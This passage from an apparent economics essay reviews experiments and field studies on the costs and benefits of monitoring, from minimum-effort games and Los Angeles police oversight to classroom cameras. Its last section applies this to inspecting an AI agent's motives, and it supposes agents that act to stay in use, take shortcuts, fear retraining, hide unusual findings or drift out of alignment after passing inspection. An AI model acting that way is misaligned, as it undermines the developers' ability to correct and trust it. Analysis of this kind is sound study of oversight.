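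Many of the agents who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Falk and Kosfeld also imposed a minimum of 10 on some agents themselves, instead of letting the principal choose. These agents gave more than agents whose principal had chosen the same minimum, so the limit alone does not explain why agents gave less.

### Repeating the experiment

In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with a total of 476 students. Many agents again gave less when the principal set a minimum, but the reductions were usually too few or too small to make the minimum significantly less effective overall. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the original study and classifies the outcome as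 mixed.

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's own experiment involved 440 students in the German cities of Jena and Konstanz. An agent chose an effort between 1 and 10. At an effort of 1, he earned 99 points and the principal earned 1, and at an effort of 7 they earned 75 each. The principal could leave him free or require an effort of at least 2 or at least 3. Everyone played ten rounds with a new partner each time, matched so that an agent's behaviour could not influence the principals he met later. About half of the students played in a laboratory and the rest online, mostly from home.

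| Lowest effort the principal allowed | Average effort in the laboratory | Average effort online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no control) | 3.46 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 3.60 |

Control didn't lower average effort in the laboratory or online. In the laboratory, it raised average effort only slightly because two effects almost cancelled out. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's estimates imply that agents chose the lowest effort 49% of the time when they were not controlled. A minimum of 2 raised each of those choices from 1 to 2, which added 0.49 to the average. Other agents responded to control by reducing their effort, which lowered the average by 0.44. Online, the first effect was slightly larger and the second was less than half as large.

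The effect of control on principals' earnings depended on the mix of agents. With a minimum of 3, a principal gains 28 points from an agent who would otherwise choose 1, but loses 46 points if an agent responds by dropping from 7 to 3. If all agents were of these two kinds, the minimum would raise average earnings when there were more than 1.6 of the first kind for each of the second. In the experiment, about half of the agents chose the lowest effort allowed in most rounds, while 28% of agents in the laboratory and 17% online usually reduced their effort under control. Principals earned the most with the highest minimum, and they chose it about 70% of the time. In Zurich, by contrast, most principals who could set a minimum of 5 or 10 had chosen not to.

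These results make it hard to predict the overall effect of control on any particular group of agents. The evidence that a sizeable minority of agents reacts badly to control is much stronger than the evidence that control makes principals worse off.

### Closeness, fairness and rules

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer compared students in the laboratory with students online to test the economist Bruno Frey's 1993 hypothesis that control does more damage in close relationships than in distant ones. Students in the laboratory had at least seen each other before the session, while those online had not. The results fit the hypothesis, but the difference in closeness was slight, and the students at home also had more distractions and more freedom to do something else.

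Other experiments manipulated closeness more strongly, with conflicting results. Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold let some pairs play a coordination game together first, and found that control then reduced effort more in these pairs than in pairs without a shared experience. But Paolo Masella, Stephan Meier and Philipp Zahn found control about equally effective within groups and between them. They had sorted people into groups by their taste in paintings and had the groups compete in a quiz.

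The way a principal imposes control may matter more. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found that agents withheld effort only when the principal imposed control one-sidedly and without regard for fair procedure. In *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, the principal limited how generously the agent could repay an investor. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and agent had the same financial interests. These costs were smaller when the principal controlled the agent through impersonal rules, which apply to everybody and so reveal little about what the principal thinks of one agent.

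### Checking real work

In all of these games, the principal controls the agent by ruling out some of his choices. This gives her no new information, because she sees his effort either way. The results apply to monitoring only if agents react to being checked as they react to a minimum effort requirement.

*Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval 2004; final version 2008) comes closer to studying monitoring in the ordinary sense. Agents did a real task, moving along a curve on a screen to reach as high an output as possible. An output of 40 cost nothing, but the desired output of 75 required quick steps that cost the agent 20 points on average. Agents earned 100 unless an audit showed that they had produced less than 75. Their pay then dropped to 60, or to 20 if they had produced less than 40.

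The principal chose the probability of an audit, m, and told him what it was. A selfish agent who stops at 40 expects 100 − 40m, and one who goes on to 75 keeps 80. He therefore does the full work if

100 − 40m ≤ 80

or m is at least 50%. Audits up to a probability of 20% were free to the principal. A probability of 50% cost her 15 points and certainty cost her 84. In one version she also earned 2.5 points for each unit of output, so it was worth paying 15 to raise output from 40 to 75. In another she received a flat 180 points whatever he produced.

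Dickinson and Villeval tested each of these two versions with two kinds of relationship. Some agents were paired with a new, anonymous principal each time, while others kept the same principal throughout and talked to her face to face before they started.

Most agents worked harder when an audit was more likely, in both kinds of relationship, and few principals trusted their agents enough to do without audits. Dickinson and Villeval found some evidence that more auditing reduced effort when the chance of an audit was already above the 50% needed to motivate a selfish agent, the pair knew each other, and the principal profited from the agent's output. The effect is plausible under these conditions because above 50%, further audits give a selfish agent no additional reason to work, so stronger incentives don't mask a loss of goodwill. When the principal's income is fixed, the agent can also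 see an audit as enforcing a standard rather than as an attempt to get more out of him.

However, the pairs who knew each other differed from the strangers both in having met and in continuing to work together. An agent who keeps the same principal can reduce his output after heavy auditing, hoping she will audit him less next time. The experiment's design doesn't separate this kind of bargaining from a reaction to hurt feelings.

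Dickinson and Villeval also found that a significant share of agents produced the desired output when the principal had shown no willingness to check. They cite two related experiments. Günther Schulze and Björn Frank found that monitoring deterred corruption but also destroyed people's intrinsic motivation to be honest. Ernst Fehr and John List found that an explicit threat of punishment made people less trustworthy, while people responded generously to someone who could have made such a threat but didn't.

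### What agents may infer from control

Falk and Kosfeld attributed their result to reciprocity. An agent who is inclined to help the principal sees a required minimum as a sign of distrust and responds with less effort. An agent who cares only about how the money is divided would not react this way, because a minimum below what he meant to give still lets him choose the division he prefers.

Reciprocity can mean punishing distrust or rewarding trust. Gabriel Burdin, Simon Halliday and Fabio Landini separated the two in 2018 by letting a third party, who gained nothing from the agent's effort, decide whether to impose a minimum in some games. Without a minimum, agents gave more when the principal had left them free than when the third party had. With a minimum, they gave about the same in both cases. If agents were punishing the principal for her distrust, they should have given less when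 she imposed the minimum than when the third party did. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found a similar pattern when they compared effort in the laboratory with effort online. Laboratory effort was higher by 0.67 without control and by almost nothing under the higher minimum.

The distinction matters to a principal deciding what monitoring to acquire. If agents reward her for choosing not to control them, they do so only when they know she could have controlled them. A cheap camera that she visibly leaves switched off might then help her more than no camera, whereas in many of the strategic models she does best if she cannot look.

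Dirk Sliwka's 2007 model explains how control can backfire even if agents feel no resentment or gratitude. Some agents are always fair, some are always selfish, and the rest are conformists who do what they believe most others do. The principal knows more than a new agent about how people in the firm behave, so if she sets a minimum, conformists conclude that selfishness is common and become selfish too. If 30% of agents are fair, 20% selfish and 50% conformist, a minimum that convinced the conformists that selfishness is common would cut the cooperative share of the workforce from 80% to 30%.

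Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer looked for such an effect by paying agents to guess how many principals would choose each level of control. These guesses were not significantly related to how strongly an agent reciprocated. That counts somewhat against Sliwka's explanation, although a guess about principals only indirectly measures an agent's beliefs about other agents.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, consider a principal who knows more than the agent about the task or about his ability. She is more likely to offer a bonus when she knows the task is hard, because the agent's own impression of it may then put him off. The bonus therefore carries bad news. Suppose a task costs the agent 1 if it is easy and 3 if it is hard, with equal probability, and is worth 2.2 to him for its own sake. He would do it unpaid, since he expects a cost of 2. If principals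 offer a bonus for 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, an agent who receives an offer expects a cost of

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

He now refuses if the bonus is below 0.4, and even a larger bonus leaves him less willing to repeat the task without pay. (The numbers are not from the article.) Close supervision could have the same effect if supervisors mostly watch people they expect to fail.

The minimum-effort experiments can't test Bénabou and Tirole's theory, because agents in them learn nothing discouraging about the task or themselves. The agents read the exact cost of every choice from a table, and choosing a number takes no ability. Any loss of motivation of the kind the theory describes would therefore be in addition to the effect the experiments measure.

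### Hiding ability from a principal who will use it

Experiments on the ratchet effect test a more calculating response, holding back now to avoid harder terms later. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval (2011) let firms make new offers to workers whose earlier choices might have revealed their productivity. Without competition, many productive workers restricted their output. This nearly disappeared when firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. A worker with other offers can reveal his productivity and still be paid for it, while one who hides it when jobs are scarce risks not being hired.

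The experimenters in that study assigned productivity as a number. *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew, 2018) instead gave participants actual work at a piece rate, where good performance could make the later terms less favourable. Participants again held back when the experimenters evaluated them individually, but they held back less when the evaluation depended on the output of a group, in which each member bears only part of the consequences of working fast.

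Both experiments support the prediction that people hide ability from a principal who will use what she learns against them. Neither experiment shows that a direct test of productivity would make her worse off. In the example with fast and slow repairmen, such a test helped the owner.

### Experts who know that others can see their advice

Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes (2018) tested the effect of transparency on advice in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. Committee members received private information that was more accurate for some than for others, discussed it and voted. They had an incentive to appear competent to observers. Under secrecy, observers saw only the committee's decision. In a second condition they also saw the members' votes, and in a third they saw both the votes and the discussion.

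Secrecy let committee members share what they knew at little risk to their reputations. Under transparency, committees combined their information less well, both in the discussion and in the vote, and their error rates were sharply different. Most of the model's predictions held, but participants revealed more under transparency than predicted. Some people seem to be honest even when it makes them look less able, which would also reduce the conformity in Prat's model of a single expert. The experiment supports the idea that reputation incentives can distort advice when others observe it, but it doesn't test Prat's condition for when a principal should avoid seeing an expert's choice.

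Information about colleagues can also reduce effort when no principal is using it to judge ability. Sonntag and Zizzo (2018), in *Personal accountability and cooperation in teams*, had people do real work for a joint product and varied how easily team members could trace output to individuals. People produced much less, and their effort declined faster, when output was highly traceable than when it was not or when they could choose whether to trace it. Those who could choose didn't have to learn which colleagues were doing little, and this limited the decline.

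### Small stakes and short relationships

In a game between strangers who will never meet again, an agent who gives less to a principal who controls him cannot be bargaining for better treatment, so his reaction is not strategic. The reaction isn't just surprise at an unfamiliar game either, because it grew slightly stronger over the ten rounds of Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's experiment.

The stakes in that experiment were low, however. Raising effort from 1 to 7 cost an agent at most €4.80, and a required minimum of 3 cost him at most €0.60. Such goodwill may disappear when effort means working late for years, or control may offend more when it affects someone's livelihood. One comparison suggests that low stakes exaggerate the harm from control. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee, making the choices hypothetical, control worked less well than when participants played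 for money.

In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, a ratchet experiment that David Cooper, John Kagel, Wei Lo and Qing Liang Gu (1999) ran in China with students and managers, much higher payments led inexperienced participants to play more strategically. The managers also became more strategic when the instructions described the game as one between firms and planners. Students who play an abstract game for a few euros may therefore underuse the tactics that experienced employees know well.

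One-shot games also leave out the future gains that give a principal a reason to keep her word. They cannot show whether better monitoring would undermine a promised bonus, or whether an employer could protect a reputation for not interfering. Workers in a laboratory cannot avoid strict principals by choosing a different employer. If people who dislike control leave firms that use it, those firms may see little reduction in effort among the workers who stay but find it harder to recruit.

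### The untested threat of dismissal

No laboratory experiment seems to have directly tested Crémer's mechanism, in which a principal who can recognise a good agent no longer dismisses him after a bad result. Research on minimum requirements leaves out ability, and in ratchet experiments the principal infers productivity from the agent's own choices. The experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening described earlier concerns initiative and the right to decide, and its agents do not work to keep their jobs.

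A direct test could follow the repairman's trial year. Agents of unequal ability would choose how much effort to make, unseen by the principal, and then succeed or fail. The principal would see the result and decide whether to keep the agent for a second, more valuable task. Half of the principals, chosen at random, would also learn their agent's ability before deciding. If Crémer's argument is right, their agents would make less effort from the start. In a further group, principals would have to commit to a dismissal rule before learning anything, to test whether commitment restores the effort. Since principals might also keep a failed agent out of kindness, some sessions would need a computer to make the decision purely to maximise the principal's earnings.

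## Police, committees, factories and public offices under closer observation

Outside the laboratory, people's careers can depend on what an observer sees. Economists have studied police officers, central bankers, factory workers and civil servants before and after a change in how closely others could watch them. These studies show how people behave in real jobs, but monitoring was seldom the only thing that changed.

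### Complaints and the officer who drives on

Many public agencies learn about their officials' mistakes mainly from complaints. An online shop can rely on complaints, because a customer whose parcel doesn't arrive will report it. But a guilty suspect won't complain that an officer let him go, and neither will an immigrant who gets a visa by mistake. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an account of Canice Prendergast's research, explains that officials can therefore stay out of trouble by giving people what they want, much as the worker in Prendergast's theory of yes men gives his manager the answer she expects.

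Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, finds that client feedback helps when clients want what the principal wants, but can do harm when they don't. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, argues that an agency may then do best to ignore some legitimate complaints, because this protects officials who make correct but unwelcome decisions.

Prendergast's *Drive and Wave* (2021) models a police officer who can do nothing about a suspect, confront him lawfully, or confront him with excessive force, which makes an arrest more likely. The suspect may complain about force, and the victim of the crime may complain that the officer did nothing. Even an officer who intends to stay within the law runs some risk, because the encounter may escalate or investigators may misjudge it.

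A numerical example, not Prendergast's own, shows how the officer's choice depends on the penalty. Suppose a lawful confrontation is worth 2 to the officer, net of effort, and using force adds 1. Let S be his expected penalty when an encounter involves force or seems to, which happens 80% of the time if he intends to use force and 20% of the time if he doesn't. Confronting the suspect is then worth 3 − 0.8S to him if he intends to use force and 2 − 0.2S if he doesn't.

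| Expected penalty (S) | Do nothing | Confront lawfully | Confront with force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.4 | −6.6 |

He uses force if S is below about 1.7, polices lawfully if it is between 1.7 and 10, and does nothing if it is above 10. If he also expected a penalty of 1 for neglecting a crime, he would police lawfully until S reached 15. But if a lawful confrontation were worth only 0.1 to him before any penalty, and he expected no penalty for neglect, he would go straight from using force to doing nothing when S passed about 1.4. In that case, no penalty for force could make him police lawfully.

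More scrutiny on behalf of suspects therefore helps up to a point, which depends on how much the officer has to fear from victims. Prendergast thinks the officer has little to fear, because victims rarely know what a proper investigation would have involved. Prendergast expects body cameras to have the same two effects as a higher S, because they make suspects' complaints more credible.

### Los Angeles, 1998 to 2006

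In the 1990s, members of an anti-gang squad in the Rampart division of the Los Angeles Police Department committed crimes including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. In 1998 the department began investigating every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for wrongdoing between 1992 and 1997, and 60 in 1998. In 1999 an investigation took nearly nine months on average, and the officer could not be promoted or transferred until it ended.

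The backlog became so large that in November 2002 the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, without publicising the change. The number of complaints upheld fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006, although the total number of complaints stayed above 5,000 a year.

Prendergast uses the number of arrests per reported crime to measure how actively officers worked.

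| | 1998 to 2002 | 2002 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests per crime, all crimes | Fell 40% | Returned to the 1998 level |
| Arrests per crime, serious crimes | Fell 29% | Recovered about half the loss |
| Narcotics arrests | Fell 45% | Returned to the 1998 level |
| Prostitution arrests | Fell 40% | Rebounded |
| Sheriff's Department, arrests per crime, all crimes | Changed by no more than 4% | Changed by no more than 4% |

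Arrests per crime fell at 17 of the Los Angeles city police's 18 stations after 1998 and rose at 17 of 18 after 2002. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county, had no comparable reform. Its arrests per crime changed little, even at the nine stations surrounded by city police territory. The FBI and the highway patrol, which make arrests inside the city, did not show the same fall and recovery either.

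A panel that reviewed the scandal, quoted by ProMarket, reported that many officers responded only to radio calls and otherwise chose to "smile and wave". In a 2003 survey, more than 90% of officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept them from being proactive on the street.

Some of the evidence is weaker. If officers were avoiding complaints, they should have cut back most on narcotics and prostitution arrests, where no victim would complain of neglect. Arrests for these crimes fell further, by nearly 50% according to Prendergast's summary, but other arrests fell almost as much, and station-level data show no clear difference. Prendergast takes this as a sign that officers had little to fear from victims of any crime. The effect on serious crimes is also smaller in a direct comparison with the Sheriff's stations. Arrests per crime fell by about 26% relative to those stations if every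 station and type of crime counts equally, but by only 12% if every individual crime counts equally.

### Was the public worse off?

Murders in the area policed by the city rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002, while the Sheriff's Department recorded no increase. The city's murders then fell by 35% by 2006. Arrests dropped more for murder than for any other crime, from 1.08 per murder to 0.67, so criminals are more likely to have noticed the change for murder than for other crimes. But murders in the city had been falling unusually fast before 1998, and some of the increase may have been a return to a more normal level. In a group of nearby cities, murders rose by 17% over the same four years. Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime as a whole, because the city's record between 1998 and 2002 doesn't stand out from the rest of California's.

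People whom the police might have stopped or hurt may have gained from the stricter rules. Consistent data on force start only in 2001, but Prendergast reports that recorded force per serious crime rose by 35% once oversight had weakened. Street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006. According to Chicago Booth, shootings by officers fell by 45% in 1998. Arrests had not yet fallen much, so officers may have become more careful before they became less active. Evidence about officers' own safety is contradictory. In Chicago Booth's early account, assaults on officers fell by 30% between 1997 and 2001, but the 2021 paper reports that they rose by half in 2000–2002.

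Whether the public lost overall depends on how much weight one gives to these gains, so Prendergast declines to call the reform inefficient. Some of the lost arrests may also have depended on unlawful force, and losing those could be an improvement. Arrests per crime fell most in mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods.

A change of leadership could instead explain the recovery after 2002. William Bratton became chief of police that year, and Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009), in *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, credit his leadership together with the reforms that the city had agreed with the federal government. They found that the department was doing better work as well as more of it. A larger share of stops led to an arrest, a larger share of arrests led to felony charges, and the use of serious force had fallen every year since 2004. The comparison with the Sheriff's Department cannot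 rule out this explanation, because Bratton ran only the city police. The study is not wholly independent, however, because Bratton asked for it and a foundation supporting the department paid for it, according to Police Magazine's *Report Shows Gains by LAPD* (2009).

The two accounts also disagree about whether monitoring fell. Complaints led to punishment far less often after 2002, but supervisors gained a computer system that tracked officers' use of force and the complaints against them, and captains had to answer for crime in their areas. The department may therefore have replaced one kind of monitoring with another that gave officers less reason to stay in their cars.

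### Police oversight in other cities

Evidence from other cities provides some support for Prendergast. Lan Shi's 2009 study of Cincinnati, which had a riot in 2001 after a police shooting, attributed a 36% fall in arrests for minor offences to the higher penalties that officers expected for mistakes. But Chanin and Sheats (2017), in *Depolicing as Dissent Shirking*, looked at arrest rates in ten places that the US Justice Department had investigated and found no sign that officers became less active, although officers in several of those places said they had.

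Public anger may explain some of the difference. After a scandal, witnesses may stop cooperating, fewer people may call the police, and officers may feel under attack, whatever happens to the rules. Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, separated the effect of oversight from that of public anger in Chicago by studying police union memos that made officers more careful. Serious complaints fell, while crime and officers' effort did not change. After a later scandal, crime rose. A newer version, a chapter in *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), traces the extra oversight to court rulings that drew almost no public reaction. Public anger cannot easily explain the recovery in Los Angeles, since the public didn't know the rules had changed, but it may have contributed to the fall.

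*Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) also suggests that the effect of oversight depends on circumstances. Chicago assigned complaints against officers to supervising investigators more or less at random. Before the scandal, officers whose complaints went to stricter supervisors made more arrests than those whose complaints went to more lenient ones, but after it they made fewer.

The public may lose little even when officers do less. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, studied a 2011 federal investigation of the Seattle police that caused no great public outcry. Officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative, and traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up over 90% of the reduction. Campbell found no detectable rise in serious crime and could rule out an increase of more than 2 to 3%. Seattle's officers seem to have given up mostly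 work that did little to prevent crime, whereas in Los Angeles arrests for murder also fell.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had recorded its meetings for years, but most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

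Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used this change to look for discipline, where members prepare better because others will see their work, and conformity, where they avoid saying anything that might make them look less able, as experts do in Prat's model. Hansen and colleagues sorted speech into topics by computer and compared newer members with longer-serving ones. Newer members have stronger reputation incentives because outsiders know less about their ability. If both groups faced the same economic events, a difference in their reactions is more likely to come from the prospect of publication.

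They found both effects. Newer members covered more topics and referred to more data than before in the prepared discussion of the economy, but they took less part in the back-and-forth when the committee debated policy.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether other members took up their topics after they spoke. The members who reacted most to publication became more influential, which suggests that the gain from discipline was larger. But members may take up a topic without making a better decision about interest rates, and the transcripts don't record objections that members kept to themselves.

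The five-year delay may also have limited the harm, as Prat's model would suggest, because outsiders already know how the economy turned out by the time they read the transcripts. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the committee broadcast its meetings live.

### Curtains in a factory

Ethan Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China whose managers could see every production line across an open floor. He placed Chinese-born students among the workers, who didn't know the students were researchers. Experienced workers showed the students quicker ways to do the job but went back to the official method whenever a manager approached. They had found hiding an improvement easier than explaining it, and a manager who saw an unfamiliar method might treat it as a mistake.

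Bernstein then had curtains hung around four of the factory's 32 lines. Over the following months, these lines produced roughly 10 to 15% more than before. Workers could move between tasks to clear a bottleneck and try out changes together before showing them to anyone. Managers could no longer watch how the work was done, but they could still count finished units and defects.

This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of initiative, but the curtains also shut out distractions and may have made each line feel more like a team. Four lines are a small sample, and workers may try harder for a time just because they were chosen for an experiment, although the gains lasted for months. Managers might have got the same improvement without curtains by promising to leave unfamiliar methods alone, if the workers believed them.

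### Civil servants in Nigeria and Pakistan

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, 2018) compares 63 organisations in Nigeria's federal civil service. It combines a survey of how each organisation managed its staff with engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects, such as wells, schools and roads. Project completion rates were about 18% higher in organisations that gave officials one standard deviation more autonomy, and about 14% lower in those that relied one standard deviation more on incentives and monitoring.

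These are correlations, and an organisation may monitor its staff closely because its projects keep failing, which would produce the same pattern even if monitoring helped. The survey also measured incentives and monitoring together, so the low completion rates might come from badly designed rewards. Rasul and Rogger argue that the work needs judgement, and that officials who have to meet detailed targets cannot adapt a project to local problems.

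An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, gives better evidence about cause and effect. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with about 600 officials who bought supplies such as paper and pens for government offices. Government auditors had to approve the purchases before suppliers were paid, and could keep asking for more documents. The researchers gave some officials more cash to spend without prior approval and limited the documents the auditors could demand. They offered others a bonus for good performance.

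Giving officials more autonomy lowered the prices they paid for goods of the same quality by about 9%. Prices fell most where auditors had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they lowered prices where auditors were prompt. Where auditors were slow, officials could expect long delays whatever they did, so they had little to gain from finding a cheaper supplier.

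Here the harm came from the auditors' power to use their information to hold up purchases. They were agents too, with little reason to hurry, and every extra document gave them another chance to delay. If they had checked the same purchases after payment, they would have learned as much without delaying anything. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against giving a slow monitor a veto than against letting the government know what its officials buy.

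### Where closer monitoring worked

The charity Seva Mandir ran small, single-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, where teachers were often absent. In *Incentives Work* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan describe an experiment in which the charity gave cameras to about half of 113 schools, chosen at random. A pupil took a time-stamped photograph of the teacher with the class at the beginning and end of each day. The charity paid these teachers according to the number of days with valid photographs.

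Absence fell by 21 percentage points, to about half the rate in the other schools, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The higher scores suggest that teachers taught when they came to school, although they could have come and done nothing. Duflo and colleagues conclude from the timing of attendance within each month that the teachers responded strongly to the money, so cameras without the pay rule might have achieved much less.

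A similar scheme for government nurses in the same region shows why the rule matters. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster found that time-stamping machines and the threat of pay cuts raised attendance at first. The health administration then excused more and more absences instead of acting on the records, and after about 16 months the effect had disappeared.

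Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied call-centre employees who raised money for charities and earned more if they reported more pledges. The employer called back some of the supposed donors to catch invented pledges. In the experiment, it varied how much of this checking employees could notice, while still measuring how much they cheated. Many employees invented more pledges when checks seemed rarer, but a substantial number behaved the same way throughout. Those who thought the employer treated them badly were more likely to increase their cheating. The results don't suggest that less checking made employees more honest.

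Checks can also reduce theft when officials know about them in advance. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials in some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the chance was otherwise about 4%. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending unaccounted for was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

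### What separates these cases

Closer monitoring is most likely to backfire when people can improve their observed record while doing worse work. An officer in Los Angeles could improve his record by staying in the car, and a factory worker could look more obedient by using a slower method. The teacher, however, could improve her record only by coming to school, and the caller only by reporting fewer false pledges, both of which the employer wanted.

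How the observer uses the information also matters. Seva Mandir paid by a formula that everyone knew in advance, which left it little room to change its response later. The auditors in Punjab and the managers in the factory could interfere case by case, so the people under them had to guard against interference as well as do the work.

Rasul, Rogger and Martin Williams (2021) studied more than 3,600 tasks in Ghana's civil service to see whether the type of task matters. As in Nigeria, organisations that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer tasks, but the relationship was less negative when it was clear to officials beforehand what a task required. This fits the Federal Reserve's experience, where members did better at preparing facts and figures but worse at open debate.

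These distinctions come from comparing a few cases whose results were already known, so they explain past results better than they predict what a new monitoring scheme will do. In all of the cases, the observer mainly saw more of what people did. None of the studies tests what happens when a principal learns an agent's ability or motives directly, which is what matters in Crémer's argument.

Los Angeles might have done better to monitor more of its officers' work rather than less. Prendergast suggests checking a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers had followed them up. An officer who drove past a crime would then also risk being caught, and the department could continue to investigate complaints about force. More monitoring may therefore correct the problems of one-sided monitoring, if the principal has the resources to check the other side of the work.

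## What perfect inspection of an AI agent's motives would change

An AI developer may be able to learn more about her agent's motives than the employers in the field studies could. She can run copies of the agent, as in the simulation games. She can also study its internals and often read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Suppose she could learn the agent's exact aims at no cost.

A principal who could inspect an AI agent's motives perfectly still wouldn't know how capable it was, what it would discover while working, or what its aims would be after another month of use. She also might not need to give the agent incentives.

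### Agents that need no incentives

Unlike a human worker, an AI agent has no inherent values, because its "values" are the objectives its designers programmed, as LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The agent's aims therefore don't inherently conflict with the principal's, though LaCroix expects conflicts in practice because designers cannot specify an objective completely and correctly.

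If a principal could inspect an AI agent's motives perfectly, most of the harm from monitoring would disappear. A fully aligned agent would take care without the threat of dismissal and improve its skills without the promise of a reward. It would report an unusual finding even if this made it look less able, and it would have no reason to game a test.

Initiative is a less obvious case. In the simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can lose from being better informed even when she and the agent always favour the same project. Her payoff is then E + (1 − E)², where E is the chance that she learns what the projects are worth. It falls from 1 to 0.75 as E rises from zero to one half, because searching takes the agent effort, and the agent searches less when she is more likely to learn the answer herself.

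An AI agent's search uses computing power, which the principal pays for. If the agent counts that bill as she does, it still searches with intensity 1 − E, but her payoff after paying for the search is

E + (1 − E)² − (1 − E)²/2 = (1 + E²)/2

This rises steadily from 0.5 to 1. The agent searches less when the principal knows more, but now this saves her money she would have wasted. Full alignment therefore has to cover the cost of effort as well as the choice of project.

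Retraining may make incentives unnecessary even for a flawed agent. The owner of the machine could only keep or replace her repairman, while a developer can change the agent she has. If the agent expects her to retrain it and keep it in service after a failure, it has no reason to fear dismissal, whether or not she inspects it. Inspection then does no further damage to its incentives, and it shows her what to correct. But she has to rely on training to make the agent careful, and an agent that wants to keep its present aims may fear retraining as much as a repairman fears dismissal.

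Perfect inspection also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. LaCroix notes that even when principal and agent have identical incentives, the agent can do something the principal doesn't want because of a gap in information. For example, an agent with the wrong manual will still damage the machine, even if the machine is all it cares about.

### Agents whose aims overlap only in part

Suppose instead that the developer reads an agent's motives and finds that it mostly serves its users well, prefers shortcuts on tedious tasks, and acts to stay in use. She can see that it is better than a likely replacement. If a shortcut causes a failure, she will want to keep the agent anyway, and an agent that expects this has no reason to avoid shortcuts. Crémer's problem therefore remains, whether or not the agent has feelings, if the agent's choices depend on what it expects to happen to it and the developer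 decides its future after it has acted.

Perfect inspection would make it harder for a developer to keep her promises to an AI agent. She might offer to keep an agent in service longer if it discloses a flaw in its own work. If she can read its motives perfectly, she knows the least it would accept, and once it has disclosed the flaw she gains nothing by giving it more. The repairman who paid for his own training could look for other customers. An AI agent cannot go to court, may not remember earlier dealings, and often has to rely on what she says about what happens outside its current task. She could also train it to believe a promise she didn't intend to keep, and use perfect inspection to check whether the training had worked.

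However, perfect inspection would stop the agent from hiding its ability in order to avoid harder targets. The developer might not know how fast it could work, but she would see that it was holding back.

The effect on the agent's initiative depends on what else she learns. Knowing the agent's motives doesn't show her which design is best for the machine, so it gives her no new grounds for overruling a proposal. It does show her how closely their preferences match, which helps her decide how much freedom to allow, as it would help the designer who sets a cap in Bergemann and colleagues' model. She can also support the agent's search directly by giving it more computing time. But if she can also see its unfinished ideas, she may start correcting them along the way, and the agent then has less reason to develop ideas of its own.

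Whether an agent conforms also depends on what the developer doesn't know about it. An agent gains nothing by pretending to be well-meaning if the developer already knows its motives. But an agent that wanted to seem capable could still hide unusual findings, as Prat's expert does. The developer would know from its motives that its answers were unreliable, but not which ones it had changed.

A misaligned agent cannot pass a perfect inspection by imitating an aligned one, but a reading can go out of date. Suppose an aligned agent earns the developer 2 on each task and a misaligned one loses her 1. An agent that passed inspection has a 1% chance of becoming misaligned for good after each task. After t tasks, its expected value on the next one is

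3 × 0.99^t − 1

which turns negative after about 110 tasks. She would have to inspect the agent again before then. Repeated inspection is simple if it really is free, but a developer who examines a model closely only before release has no such protection.

### Excuses and the people who train the agent

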